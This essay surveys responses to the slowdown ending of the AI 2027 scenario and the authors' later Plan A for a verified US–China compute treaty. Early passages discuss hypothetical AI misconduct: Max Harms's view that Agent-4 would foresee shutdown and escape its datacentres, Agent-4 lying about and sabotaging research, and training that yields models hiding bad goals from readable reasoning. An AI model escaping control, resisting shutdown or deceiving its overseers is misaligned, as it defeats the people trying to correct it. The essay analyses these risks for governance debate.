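Max Harms, writing for himself on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, found "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. He doesn't think OpenBrain would catch Agent-4 so easily. He expects Agent-4 to have read AI 2027, to foresee that the committee might shut it down, and to escape from its datacentres as a precaution.

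*AI 2027* gives Agent-4 a reason not to escape: OpenBrain will let it design the next AI as long as it seems trustworthy. One reader replied to Harms that an AI caught escaping would face a much harsher crackdown than one caught lying about its research. These are good reasons for Agent-4 to stay in September, but they are weaker in October, when the memo has appeared in the *New York Times* and Agent-4 is about to lose OpenBrain's trust anyway.

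Harms also doubts the politics. He thinks national leaders would treat misalignment as a management problem and ask for better oversight, instead of deciding they need a fundamentally different kind of AI. He expects that if one country went back to weaker models, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, developers would take their models to other countries. He also finds the calm before the election too hopeful, and expects Donald Trump to seek a third term and divide the country.

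Harms's technical objection is to how OpenBrain arrives at Safer-2. He approves of readable reasoning and of not training the written thoughts directly, but he warns that people who choose among AIs by how safe they seem are still selecting for the appearance of safety. OpenBrain does something like this when it tries many training methods, reads the resulting models' thoughts, and keeps the method that seems to work. That method might instil the right goals, or it might produce a model whose bad goals don't show up in its written thoughts. In the story, OpenBrain finds the first kind of method, but it has no sure way of telling the two apart.

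Lifland partly answered this when he told AXRP, without mentioning Harms, that the team wrote the ending to explore what happens "if we condition on success". Any story that gets from the October 2027 vote to a world under human control will need some improbable events. Harms accepts this too. He says the ending isn't meant to be realistic and calls it an "exercise in hope", though he thinks it is even less realistic than the authors do.

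But assuming success doesn't show that the authors chose the least improbable way to achieve it. Harms thinks only a global moratorium seems likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to bring about. The authors could still be right that muddling through is the most likely route to success, since a safer route may also be less likely to be taken. They and Harms disagree about how often muddling through would work, but neither has given a figure.

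## How readers, officials and AI companies took the slowdown ending

Harms criticised the slowdown ending as an unlikely story. Other readers, including some who had seen the disclaimers, argued with it as if it were a policy. But treating the ending as a blueprint would mean wanting to carry out its steps, as well as assuming that its authors liked it. Between April 2025 and June 2026, hardly anyone seems to have wanted to carry them out.

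### Readers who saw a choice of two futures

The day after *AI 2027* appeared, Sergey predicted in *LessDoom*, a short response on his blog, that its disclaimers wouldn't change how people took it. He wrote that if a document describes one future where people do what its authors think is right and get abundance and democracy, and another where they do the wrong things and die, most readers will "view this as a serious policy endorsement".

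Sergey's own summary supports his prediction. In it, he says the slowdown leads to democracy, which the ending leaves in doubt, and he treats the authors as approving of much more than the vote to slow down.

Sergey then argued against the policy, saying that an American slowdown would make Chinese companies much more likely to win. He complained that neither ending shows them winning, and wrote that if the authors were serious about slowing down unilaterally, they should write that scenario too. This would be a strong objection to a recommendation, since anyone who recommends a slowdown has to consider what happens if it fails, but it is weaker against a conditional forecast, which only has to describe one way of succeeding.

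A reader replied that slowing down gives a rival room to slow down too, that the two countries might cooperate, and that China's leaders might not want to race at all. The reader also pointed out that a misaligned AI would kill everyone whichever country built it, so the winner's nationality matters only if the AI does what its makers want and China would do more harm with it than the United States. The reader put the chance of that at about 50 per cent. By this point the two were discussing whether America should slow down rather than what would happen if it did.

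Another early reader came closer to treating the ending as a goal. The reader asked what ordinary people should do if they accepted the scenario's premises, and suggested investing in Nvidia, moving to the United States (because Americans would get most of the benefits in the slowdown ending), and publicising AI 2027 so that powerful politicians would push for the slowdown. The first two suggestions are ways to benefit from the forecast. The reader seems to have wanted the better of the two futures, but didn't ask anyone to merge the AI companies or set up an Oversight Committee.

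Some people did notice the disclaimers. In a discussion of *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a commenter answered the critic by quoting the footnote in which the authors deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The reply discussed whether Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, still shared most of the company's assumptions about safety, and did not dispute the denial.

### Buterin's objection to relying on one AI

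In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the most detailed objection to the slowdown ending as a strategy. He wrote that success in the scenario depends on the United States choosing to slow down at a critical moment so that people can understand what the leading AI is thinking. Even then, he couldn't see how humanity would stop depending on a single superintelligent mind staying aligned. He didn't mention the authors' own doubts about the ending.

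His argument starts from an imbalance in the story, where the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. But AI 2027 also forecasts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, even in the race ending, and people with technology that advanced should be able to protect themselves much better than they can today.

Buterin applied this to the bioweapon that kills almost everyone in the race ending. He guessed that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four. Tests that immediately told people they were infected might cut it by another factor of three, and a simple boost to the immune system by another 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thought would stop even measles from spreading. An AI could design something worse than measles, but Buterin's argument only requires a good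 chance that the attack would partly fail, because that might deter a powerful AI from trying it.

He acknowledged that these defences would work only if the leading AI did not control all the local authorities that provide physical security, could not hack everyone's defences at once, and did not persuade people that they had no need to defend themselves. He thought all these conditions could be met if people had AIs of their own, nearly as capable as the leading one, to find bugs and warn them about manipulation.

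If Buterin is right, the slowdown ending contains a serious strategic mistake. Merging the American projects helps OpenBrain stay ahead of DeepCent while it works on alignment, but it removes the companies most capable of building a second-best AI, which leaves people with little protection if alignment fails. He preferred to slow AI down through a treaty covering the most advanced hardware, and to spread defensive technology widely in the meantime.

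On AXRP, Lifland agreed that three leading companies would be much better than one for avoiding a concentration of power. But he suspected that any leader's advantages would grow as AI became more capable. For example, a company with better AIs gets more value from each chip, so it might be able to buy chips from its rivals. Buterin's proposal depends on the second-best AIs staying fairly close to the best one, but two months could be a very large gap during a fast intelligence explosion.

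Buterin and AI 2027 therefore object, for similar reasons, to the slowdown ending as a plan. A reader who knew AI 2027 only from his response would probably think it recommended the strategy he disagrees with.

### What the retellings left out

Many people never saw the disclaimers because they learned about AI 2027 secondhand. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, said in its podcast interview with Kokotajlo that about a million people had visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and that video adaptations had millions of views.

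One of these videos, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, was by 80,000 Hours itself, whose team filmed it in mid-2025. The presenter, Aric Floyd, recounts both endings. He doesn't mention that *AI 2027* does not recommend the slowdown ending, but he gives viewers most of the reasons not to recommend it. They hear that humanity muddles through, gets lucky, and ends up with "some sort of oligarchy". One critic in the video calls the easy alignment "a fantasy story", and another thinks the public would reject both endings. Floyd finds it scary that even in the good ending, fewer than a dozen people control most of the Earth's resources.

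But the video makes AI 2027 feel more like a choice. Floyd introduces it as a prediction of human extinction "unless we make different choices". At the committee's vote, he asks viewers to pause and think about what they would do. A viewer who decides to slow down then hears that this is the ending in which people survive.

One speaker in the video says that companies shouldn't be allowed to build superintelligence until they know how to make it safe and democratically accountable, and that in the meantime he usually argues for transparency. Nobody in the video suggests copying the merger or the committee from the slowdown ending. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the committee was right to slow down but that what followed was still alarming, which is close to what the authors think.

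Shorter accounts had less room for this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #51* summarizes the second ending by saying that OpenBrain "slows down to develop a safer system". This is accurate, but it makes the safer system sound like the natural result of slowing down, when in the story OpenBrain also needs a great deal of luck.

Much of the press coverage said little about the happy ending. The *New York Times* published its interview with Kokotajlo under a headline about total AI domination, with a subheading that losing your job might be the best case. In July 2026, Axios still described AI 2027 as a report "predicting dire outcomes". People who saw only this coverage would have taken the scenario for a warning, and many may not have known that it had a second ending.

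### What JD Vance said

The best evidence about officials concerns Vice President JD Vance. On 15 May, *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat released *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. Six days later he released *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), an interview from Rome, where Vance had attended the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV.

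"I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance told the podcast's host, adding that he hadn't listened to the episode. He gave no title or author, but Kokotajlo had been on the podcast days before, so Vance almost certainly meant AI 2027. He didn't say whether he had read both endings.

In *AI #117*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Vance's remarks on AI at length. Vance took some dangers seriously but doesn't seem to have accepted much of the forecast. He expected a "relatively slow pace of change", which is nearly the opposite of an intelligence explosion in 2027. He also doubted that AI would put large numbers of people out of work. He said that there are more bank tellers now than before cash machines, and that AI might let truck drivers sleep more and earn higher wages.

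Vance worried more about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots that don't serve their interests. He also feared a world with no cybersecurity, where nobody's bank account is safe and AI has made communications systems in space hostile or useless. He brought up AI 2027 immediately after these last two dangers. Hacking is a major theme in the paper, but the main danger it describes is that AIs will deceive their makers and take over.

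The interviewer then asked whether the US government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked whether Americans would find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China didn't. The committee members who want to race in October 2027 have much the same worry, but Vance did not conclude that America should race.

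Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised. He took the answer as an "opening bid" from Vance to agree to a pause if one were necessary and China paused too. This is a generous interpretation, since Vance didn't promise a pause, conditional or otherwise. Other readers argued about whether the answer counted as a success for AI 2027. One thought the scenario had completely failed to present a pause as anything but a way of losing to China. Another replied that Washington had been preoccupied with competing with China for more than a decade, so if the Vice President didn't dismiss a pause at once, that was a real achievement for one piece of writing. The second reader is right about what Vance said, but nobody can tell from one interview how much of his openness came from AI 2027 and how much was politeness to his host.

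OpenBrain continues its research with weaker models in the slowdown ending, so the ending isn't a pause. Vance didn't mention that or any other step in the ending. He said that the American government wasn't equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Church would, which is very different from wanting a committee of officials and executives to control the technology.

In another interview, with Glenn Beck, Vance sounded more like he wanted to race. According to TheBlaze, he said America was probably 12 months, or perhaps two years, ahead of China in critical hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. He called this "not very far ahead at all" and warned that if China caught up, America might never regain its edge. In AI 2027, OpenBrain leads by only two months when the committee votes. If Vance's estimate also applied to the AIs themselves, the United States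 would have time for a much longer slowdown than the one in the story, but he took the size of the lead as a reason to hurry.

Vance said he had read AI 2027, and he shared some of its concerns, but he isn't on record as wanting to take any step from the slowdown ending. No other official appears to be either, although there is too little evidence to say what members of Congress thought of the scenario.

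American policy in the weeks after publication didn't follow the slowdown ending. In May 2025, the Trump administration was pursuing a deal to send large numbers of AI chips to the Gulf, and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban had failed by July, when Buterin welcomed its defeat. Politicians were mostly occupied with other questions, so none of this shows that they had rejected the ending.

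### Anthropic and OpenAI

AI 2027 says in the reminder at the end of its slowdown ending that Anthropic and OpenAI "seem to be aiming for something like this". Its authors would like the companies to explain what they are aiming for, perhaps in a scenario of about ten pages.

The remark is about what the companies wanted before AI 2027 came out, so it can't be evidence that they took the ending as a blueprint. OpenAI, for example, had announced in July 2023 that it would try to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to help align superintelligence. The authors seem to have based OpenBrain's use of each AI to help align the next partly on the companies' plans.

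Kokotajlo described the AI companies' plans to 80,000 Hours much as they appear in the scenario. He said the companies intend to automate AI research, use it to reach superintelligence before China does, and then beat China. They say little in public about what beating China would involve, so AI 2027 shows what it might look like. He added that the story seems less wild to people inside the companies, many of whom expect something similar. But he also said we can hope this world won't come about, so he wasn't praising the companies.

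Critics also object to using each AI to align the next. Mowshowitz quotes a writer named Gabriel, who describes the strategy as starting with an AI that seems nice, using it to align a more capable one, and repeating this up to superintelligence. Gabriel objects that an AI can want good things for people without reliably doing what is good for them, because it is hard to work out what is good for someone and hard to achieve it. Mowshowitz adds that good intentions may be lost as each AI aligns the next.

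Each handover from one AI model to the next risks losing the earlier model's good intentions. If each new model independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping them (an invented figure), they would survive two handovers 81 per cent of the time and ten handovers only 35 per cent of the time. The slowdown ending has just two handovers between its first aligned model and superintelligence. It also doesn't rely on good intentions alone, since people can read the earlier models' reasoning. A company could follow the same general approach and still have much worse odds if it used more generations of models or couldn't read their reasoning.

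Anthropic and OpenAI probably aren't both aiming for this exact ending, because at most one of them can be OpenBrain, and the other would lose its AI project in the merger. They could both hope that AIs will help with alignment, though, so the authors must mean that the companies share the broad strategy of muddling through, not that they want every step.

Neither company seems to have replied with a ten-page scenario. When AXRP asked Lifland about the reception, he said that some people had submitted alternative scenarios but that these "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped". He didn't mention any from a company. A company would have good reason not to write one, because a convincing scenario would have to explain who controls the AI after things go well, and almost any specific answer would alarm somebody.

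### Why the disclaimers had limited effect

The website's design encourages readers to treat the endings as options. At the branch point, they choose between a green button for the slowdown and a red one for the race, as though they were voting on the committee. But the committee votes on a single question, while each button leads to everything the characters do over the next few years. A reader who clicks green has no way to accept the vote but reject the later choices, many of which the authors themselves reject.

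The two buttons also don't show what people would choose if they had a third option. Someone who ranks a negotiated slowdown first, the slowdown ending second and extinction last will choose green, but so will someone who thinks the slowdown ending is the best plan available. The authors' view is something like the first, but a reader who hasn't opened the box with the disclaimer could easily assume it is the second.

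Something similar happened with the authors' forecasts, though the correct information was much easier to see. Lifland told AXRP that the team at first displayed its timelines model with his estimates, labelled as his right next to the graphs. Journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo anyway, because he was better known. Lifland thought it would be better to display Kokotajlo's numbers. He also thought the name "AI 2027" was one reason so many people fixated on the year. In both cases people relied on what was most prominent or already familiar, and accurate notes did little to correct them.

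The lack of an alternative is a weaker explanation, at least for the early reactions. The authors didn't publish a full recommendation until July 2026, 15 months after the scenario, although they argued for particular policies in the meantime. Their contest for alternative scenarios produced nothing that caught on in the same way. This may explain why the impression lasted, but not why Sergey expected it after only one day.

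The misunderstanding may also have lasted because few people complained about it. AI 2027 drew more attention than Lifland had expected, around the 90th percentile of his forecast, but Buterin noticed in July 2025 that most critics were focusing on its fast timelines. When AXRP asked Lifland whether readers had got the right impression, he talked about the dates and criticism of the timelines model, but didn't mention people mistaking the ending for advice.

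Some people think better disclaimers wouldn't have helped, because a published success story works as advice whatever its authors say. They consider AI 2027 an advocacy document because it has a good ending and a bad one, and the good one contains actions specific enough for a president or vice president to imagine taking, such as centralising computing power and bringing in outside experts. An official who wants to prevent a disaster needs an example to work from, and may remember a vivid story better than a list of principles. Patrick McKenzie, a writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, made a related point about Vance. He argued that politicians and their staff will get their information from somewhere, so a persuasive essay can replace what they would otherwise have read.

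This view is a plausible warning to people who write scenarios, but its strong form doesn't fit the evidence. Sergey and Buterin both treated the slowdown ending as a strategy and argued against it. 80,000 Hours used the same ending to warn its audience about a small committee controlling the world. Vance, the kind of reader for whom the advice would matter most, responded with a question about China. A success story can evidently put readers off the methods it describes, especially when it shows who ends up in charge.

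The weaker claim, that the ending may influence officials without their saying so, is much harder to rule out. A White House adviser who borrowed the idea of merging the AI companies would have little reason to say it came from a story in which some of the people in charge after the merger dream of taking over the world.

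## What the authors argued for before July 2026

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, readers could find out what its authors did recommend by following a link offered as a taste of later work. The link very probably led to *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), an op-ed that Kokotajlo had written for Time six months earlier with Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center.

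California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI. Ball and Kokotajlo still disagreed about the bill, but they agreed that nobody knew how far AI would advance in the next decade and that the public was badly placed to find out. A few companies did most of the leading research and rarely published it. Ball and Kokotajlo thought it conceivable that companies would build world-changing systems almost entirely in secret, with nobody else aware of them except perhaps the highest levels of the American government. They considered the resulting imbalance of power incompatible with a republic.

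This nearly describes the Oversight Committee. So before the slowdown ending was published, Kokotajlo had already objected in print to the kind of arrangement that governs it.

### Four measures, and what they would have changed in the story

Ball and Kokotajlo proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary promise by the companies.

Under the first measure, a company would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in a model, even one still in development. The company's own safety plan would define "major." The company wouldn't have to explain how it got the capability, and the government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. In AI 2027, OpenBrain automates coding by about April 2027 and has an AI that beats any human at AI research by September, but the public fury comes only after the leak in October. Disclosure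 could have started the public debate months earlier, when OpenBrain had more time to spare. DeepCent would also have learned that the capability existed, but nothing more, and China had already stolen Agent-2.

The second measure would have companies publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already done to some extent. Users could then tell whether a behaviour was intended, and researchers could study the unintended cases. More people would also look for mistakes in the published principles. Ball and Kokotajlo's most important reason was democratic, since they thought people deserve to know what principles an AI follows if governments and businesses are going to depend on it.

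Publishing OpenBrain's Spec might have helped restrain the people in charge, but it wouldn't have exposed Agent-4, whose real goals weren't in it. In the slowdown ending, every committee member must approve changes to the Spec, which protects the members from each other. If the Spec were public, outsiders could also see a change that favoured the committee. Publication still wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty that a group trained into the AI without writing it in the Spec.

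The third measure would require companies to publish their safety cases, which explain why a model will pursue its intended goals, or at least why it won't cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact sensitive details, and regulators would have no power to approve or reject the safety cases. OpenBrain would have struggled to write an honest one for Agent-4 in September, when its own monitoring was turning up signs of sabotage. Outside scientists could have read it and objected, whereas in the slowdown ending OpenBrain brings in outside researchers only after the vote. But even under the measure, OpenBrain's leaders could have published something vague and continued, because nobody could have stopped them.

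The last measure would protect employees who report extreme risks or violations of the law, with the protections in SB 1047 as a starting point. Kokotajlo himself was willing to lose about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI so that he would remain free to criticise it, according to *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news site Qubit. In AI 2027, the story depends on someone leaking the alignment researchers' memo to a newspaper. If the researchers had been able to report their fears safely, they might have done so in September. That would have gained only a few weeks, but a few weeks is a significant part of OpenBrain's two-month lead.

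These measures would have informed more people sooner, but they would not have slowed AI down or limited who could control it. The op-ed also doesn't mention China. Better information doesn't guarantee a good response. In the story, the White House responds to the leak by creating the Oversight Committee, which leaves a handful of people in charge.

Ball and Kokotajlo chose transparency partly because they thought it had fewer downsides than other regulation and would attract wider support. Their op-ed therefore reflects what two people with different politics could both accept, and Kokotajlo may have wanted much more. They also discussed working across political lines in a joint interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Ball, who shared some of Kokotajlo's recommendations but had not helped write AI 2027, later went to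 work at the White House. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* mentions his move in an account of the growing number of experts who wanted more transparency.

### Advice after AI 2027

In an online Q&A after the scenario came out, a reader asked what it would take for the team to call publicly for a pause. The reader worried that prediction alone wasn't enough, and said that most people they knew who took AI 2027 seriously had responded with despair. A team member replied that the team planned to write a "playbook" of recommendations for governments and AI companies, and that they might agree about a pause, depending on what the reader meant by one. The team member gave the slowdown ending as an example, since in it developers slow down at around human-level AI and rebuild it in a safer form.

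The reply is consistent with the disclaimers, in which the authors endorse slowing down. It also suggests that they approved of going back to a safer type of AI, which is unclear from the disclaimers. But it can't have helped readers separate the forecast from the advice, because the team answered a question about policy by pointing to the ending they had asked people not to treat as a recommendation.

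By late October 2025, the team had written that they considered the extreme concentration of power in the Oversight Committee an undesirable part of the slowdown ending. They said this when introducing another scenario, in which the head of an AI company seizes power. This criticism goes further than the box at the branch point, where they mention concentration of power as a problem in the story's starting position.

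Members of the team also estimated the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 20 per cent. The chance is higher if a small group could seize power together. These estimates apply to worlds like the one in the slowdown ending, where humans have kept control of AI. A team member who put the chance at 20 per cent would see one-man rule as a serious danger even after alignment had succeeded, while someone who put it at 2 per cent might worry much more about alignment itself. The team's estimates of the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction are somewhat higher, from 10 to 30 per cent, according to Qubit.

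The authors' other main recommendation was to judge policies by "scenario scrutiny", which means writing a detailed and plausible story in which a proposal succeeds. If the writer can't find such a story, the proposal is less likely to work than it seemed. Even a plausible story may reveal side effects that the proposal's supporters hadn't mentioned. The authors think people rarely do this because it may embarrass their own side, and doing it for a rival's policy is a lot of work for little benefit in an argument.

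The AI Futures Project wrote on its blog that such work should usually be public. The team's first priority is to get the ideas right, and its second is to explain them well to a wide audience. Influencing particular powerful groups is perhaps third, though the team does talk to people in government and to partisans on both sides. This makes it somewhat less likely that the team meant the slowdown ending as a private signal to officials.

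In *Plan A*, a blog post published the day after the team's recommendation, Larsen (2026) points out that nobody has worked through the best-known rival proposals in nearly as much depth. His examples include the White House's AI Action Plan and an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. Larsen would like people to write competing scenarios, both predictions and plans.

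The slowdown ending already does much of this for one policy, since it follows a company's decision to slow down and shows the unpleasant side effects. The authors' failed attempt to write a longer slowdown was a test of the same kind. But a believable success story shows only that a policy could work, not how often it would, and a skilled writer can make a bad plan believable.

The AI Futures Project says in its launch post for *AI 2040*, the scenario that presents Plan A, that the team had spent most of its time on the project for a year. So the promised playbook was under way by about mid-2025, but until it was published readers had to rely on op-eds, blog posts and interviews. Transparency was the one demand that lasted throughout, and it expanded. In 2024 Kokotajlo was content to let companies keep their methods secret. In an interview about Plan A that Rodriguez and Cox posted on the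 Effective Altruism Forum, his first principle is to buy time and his second is "total research transparency", under which companies would no longer keep their research secret.

*Plan A*, which makes the recommendation, has a slightly different list of authors from *AI 2027*. Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt joined Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean, and Scott Alexander is not listed as an author. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Alexander's blog, presents the plan as the best course of action that Kokotajlo and his team could come up with.

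### The five plans

The introduction to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives. Together they cover the main ways the United States could respond, or fail to respond, to superintelligence.

| Plan | What happens | Where the time for safety work comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to slow down and verify that both comply | Neither side has to race |
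| B | The US leads a coalition against China | The coalition's lead over China |
| C | The leading developer slows down to work on safety | The developer's lead over its nearest rival |
| D | The race continues | Very little is available |
| S | Governments shut down the development of more advanced AI | The shutdown, perhaps lasting decades |

Each plan from A to D needs less cooperation and leaves less time than the one before. Plan S is harder to rank. It would probably need even more political will than Plan A, and it might provide more time, but it might also break down and leave everyone racing again. When a reader suggested a shutdown in which governments also dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips, one of the team answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a secret project with, say, 100,000 chips. Such a project might gain a significant advantage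 after a shutdown, but it wouldn't gain much under Plan A because everyone else would be making progress too.

How much better one plan is than another depends on how long alignment takes. If researchers can align superintelligence in a month, a developer with a modest lead can do it alone, and Plan C is nearly as safe as Plan A. If they need five years, no company's lead is long enough. If they need 30 years, even the decade or so in Plan A may be too short, and the case for Plan S becomes much stronger. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, which is roughly how long OpenBrain takes to get from the committee's vote to its first aligned model.

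Plan C also requires the leading developer to have a lead and be willing to spend it. The AI Futures Project doubts both. Kokotajlo has described asking about a hundred people at a talk, some 40 per cent of whom worked at leading AI companies, to vote on these questions by show of hands. As Qubit reports, the typical answer was that a company would be about three months ahead when it fully automated its AI research and would give up a third of that lead for safety. This comes to one month:

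time for safety = lead × share of the lead given up = 3 months × ⅓ = 1 month

A show of hands is weak evidence, since people can see how their neighbours vote and the audience at a talk isn't a random sample. But the employees in the audience knew their own companies and had little reason to make them look reckless. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts with a two-month lead and is level with DeepCent by December, so it gives up essentially all of its lead. OpenBrain is unusually cautious by this standard, since a company that gave up only a third of its lead would need to start six months ahead to slow down for as long.

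### Where the slowdown ending belongs

The slowdown ending begins as Plan C. OpenBrain, the leading developer, retreats to weaker models and uses its lead to understand them, although government officials share in the decision. In November the ending moves towards Plan B, when the President gives OpenBrain half the world's AI computing power to keep it ahead of China. The match is loose because the United States acts mostly alone, without a coalition. In December the two countries discuss something like Plan A but fail to agree. By February the President is racing to win, as in Plan D, except that OpenBrain now has an aligned model. The treaty in July resembles Plan A on paper, but by then superintelligence exists and two AIs, one of them misaligned, have arranged the terms.

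The slowdown ending is probably best described as Plan C with a large element of Plan B, though the authors don't give it a letter when they introduce the plans. In July 2026 they wrote that AI 2027 had predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", and the second of these can only be the slowdown ending. This is harsher than the scenario itself, which left open whether the committee would give up its power.

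The list helps explain how the authors can agree with the six committee members who vote to slow down and still refuse to recommend what follows. In October 2027, with two months' lead and no treaty, the committee is choosing between something like Plan C and Plan D, and C is better. The authors accept that people should generally choose the lesser evil. But they don't think anyone should advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or dictatorship while there is still time to try for a better one.

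## Plan A: the path the authors recommended in July 2026

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published on 9 July 2026, sets out the strategy its authors would rather try. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing each other, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project announced it with the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of".

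*AI 2040* moves forward year by year, like *AI 2027*, but the AI Futures Project calls it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The word "primarily" is there because the steps that put the plan into effect are recommendations and their results are forecasts. Someone who thinks China would refuse the deal is therefore disputing a forecast, while someone who would oppose the deal even if China accepted it is disputing the recommendation.

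Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the team worked from a ranked list of problems with building superintelligence. Losing control of the AIs came first, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and terrorists with bioweapons. A delay gives people more time to deal with all of these problems, but it doesn't by itself stop a few people from controlling the AIs. Much of Plan A is therefore about who gets access to them.

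ITmedia's Japanese account of the scenario, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* (2026), gives dates for most of the main stages. Kokotajlo described the preceding two years to Lawfare.

| Years | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Congress passes a modest transparency law, and AI dominates the presidential election |
| 2029 | The US and China stop developing new models but keep using existing ones |
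| 2030 | Most other countries join them in a consortium |
| 2030–35 | Companies train stronger AIs, up to the level of top human experts |
| 2035–39 | AIs stay at that level while researchers work on alignment |
| 2040 | AIs take over some powers of government, and superintelligence follows |

### A wise American government, by assumption

Plan A's central assumption is that the American government does what the authors recommend. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they have a reason to.

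This lets the authors ask whether the plan would work if America tried it, without first having to show that America would try. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox posted, the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

Even with this assumption, the government in the story acts only just in time. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the transparency law of 2027 matters but does not stop the race. By 2028, AI companies may be spending more on data centres than the United States spends on its armed forces, and partly for this reason the authors expect AI to become the main election issue. The candidates debate the five plans, and the authors leave open who wins. The winner carries out the plan they argued for, which in the main story is Plan A.

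Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that he possibly regrets having nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China, because domestic regulation may be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

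The plan also makes assumptions about dates. Larsen, who led the project, gave 2030 as his median estimate for superintelligence if nobody intervened, while Kokotajlo expected it sooner. In the scenario, the deal comes about a year before AIs could have automated coding. The team thinks the plan looks good from that starting point, but would worry much more about secret AI projects if the deal began deep in an intelligence explosion. In November, the authors published a forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, a deal in 2029 would come too late for the plan to work as they describe it.

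### Why China would accept

In the story, a series of alarming advances convinces the American government that it is losing control of the situation. But its analysts insist that China would gain a dangerous advantage if only the United States slowed down, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly.

The authors couldn't simply assume that China would agree, and Alexander says they spent more time justifying this step than almost any other. Like America's leaders, China's leaders worry that AI is moving too fast and disrupting society, and they can't rule out that it will kill everyone. They also have a reason to agree that the Americans don't have, because they are losing the race and an enforced tie would improve their position.

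The leader's reason for offering a deal is less obvious. Kokotajlo compares the deal to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which a leading power accepted limits on itself in order to limit others. But he thinks a country has much more to fear from its own AIs than from its own nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode by accident, but he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. A president also can't use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator at home, but superintelligence would be extremely useful for that. So the United States would gain something from the deal even if China were no threat.

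"At the most basic level, Plan A is an arms control deal," according to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). Like other arms control deals, it has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Alexander calls such an agreement "trustless", meaning that each side should be better off with it even if the other tries as hard as it can to break it.

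Kokotajlo expects the two governments to do more than sign a treaty. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, as American and Soviet officials were during the Second World War. Those governments had been close to enemies beforehand, and the Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project throughout, but they still managed to plan the war together.

### Finding and watching the chips

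Plan A relies on AI chips because governments can count them. Training the most advanced AIs takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can design or make them. Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China design them, and companies such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China make them.

The first step is to control new chips. The two governments tell chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check that they comply. Alexander thinks this would be fairly easy, since every important factory is in the United States, in China, or in a country that depends heavily on one of them. America already restricts some chip sales, so the deal would tighten the existing rules and let China help enforce them.

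The second step is to find the chips that companies have already bought. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as a power station produces and are very hard to hide. Inspectors can trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

Then the governments move the chips to licensed data centres, which the authors call "whitesites". Each country sends auditors to the other's whitesites to install monitoring devices and check that nobody has tampered with them. The devices show what the chips are doing, so neither government can secretly use them to train a forbidden AI. Other auditors at the factories make sure new chips go to whitesites too.

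The monitoring technology isn't ready for governments to use, but the authors think it would take only one or two years to prepare. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, so money is a small obstacle compared with politics.

While this goes on, nobody trains new frontier models. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* (2026) puts this pause at a couple of years, about as long as it would take to prepare the monitoring devices. People can still use existing AIs, so companies keep their customers and much of their income.

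The deal doesn't create a world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others verify that it does. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* (2026), sums up the idea as a "compute treaty" in place of voluntary promises from AI companies. ("Compute" is the field's word for computing power.)

### What a cheater could do with 1.5 per cent

If inspectors find 98.5 per cent of the chips, Plan A makes the worst-case assumption that China has deliberately hidden the other 1.5 per cent and is using them to build the most dangerous military AI it can.

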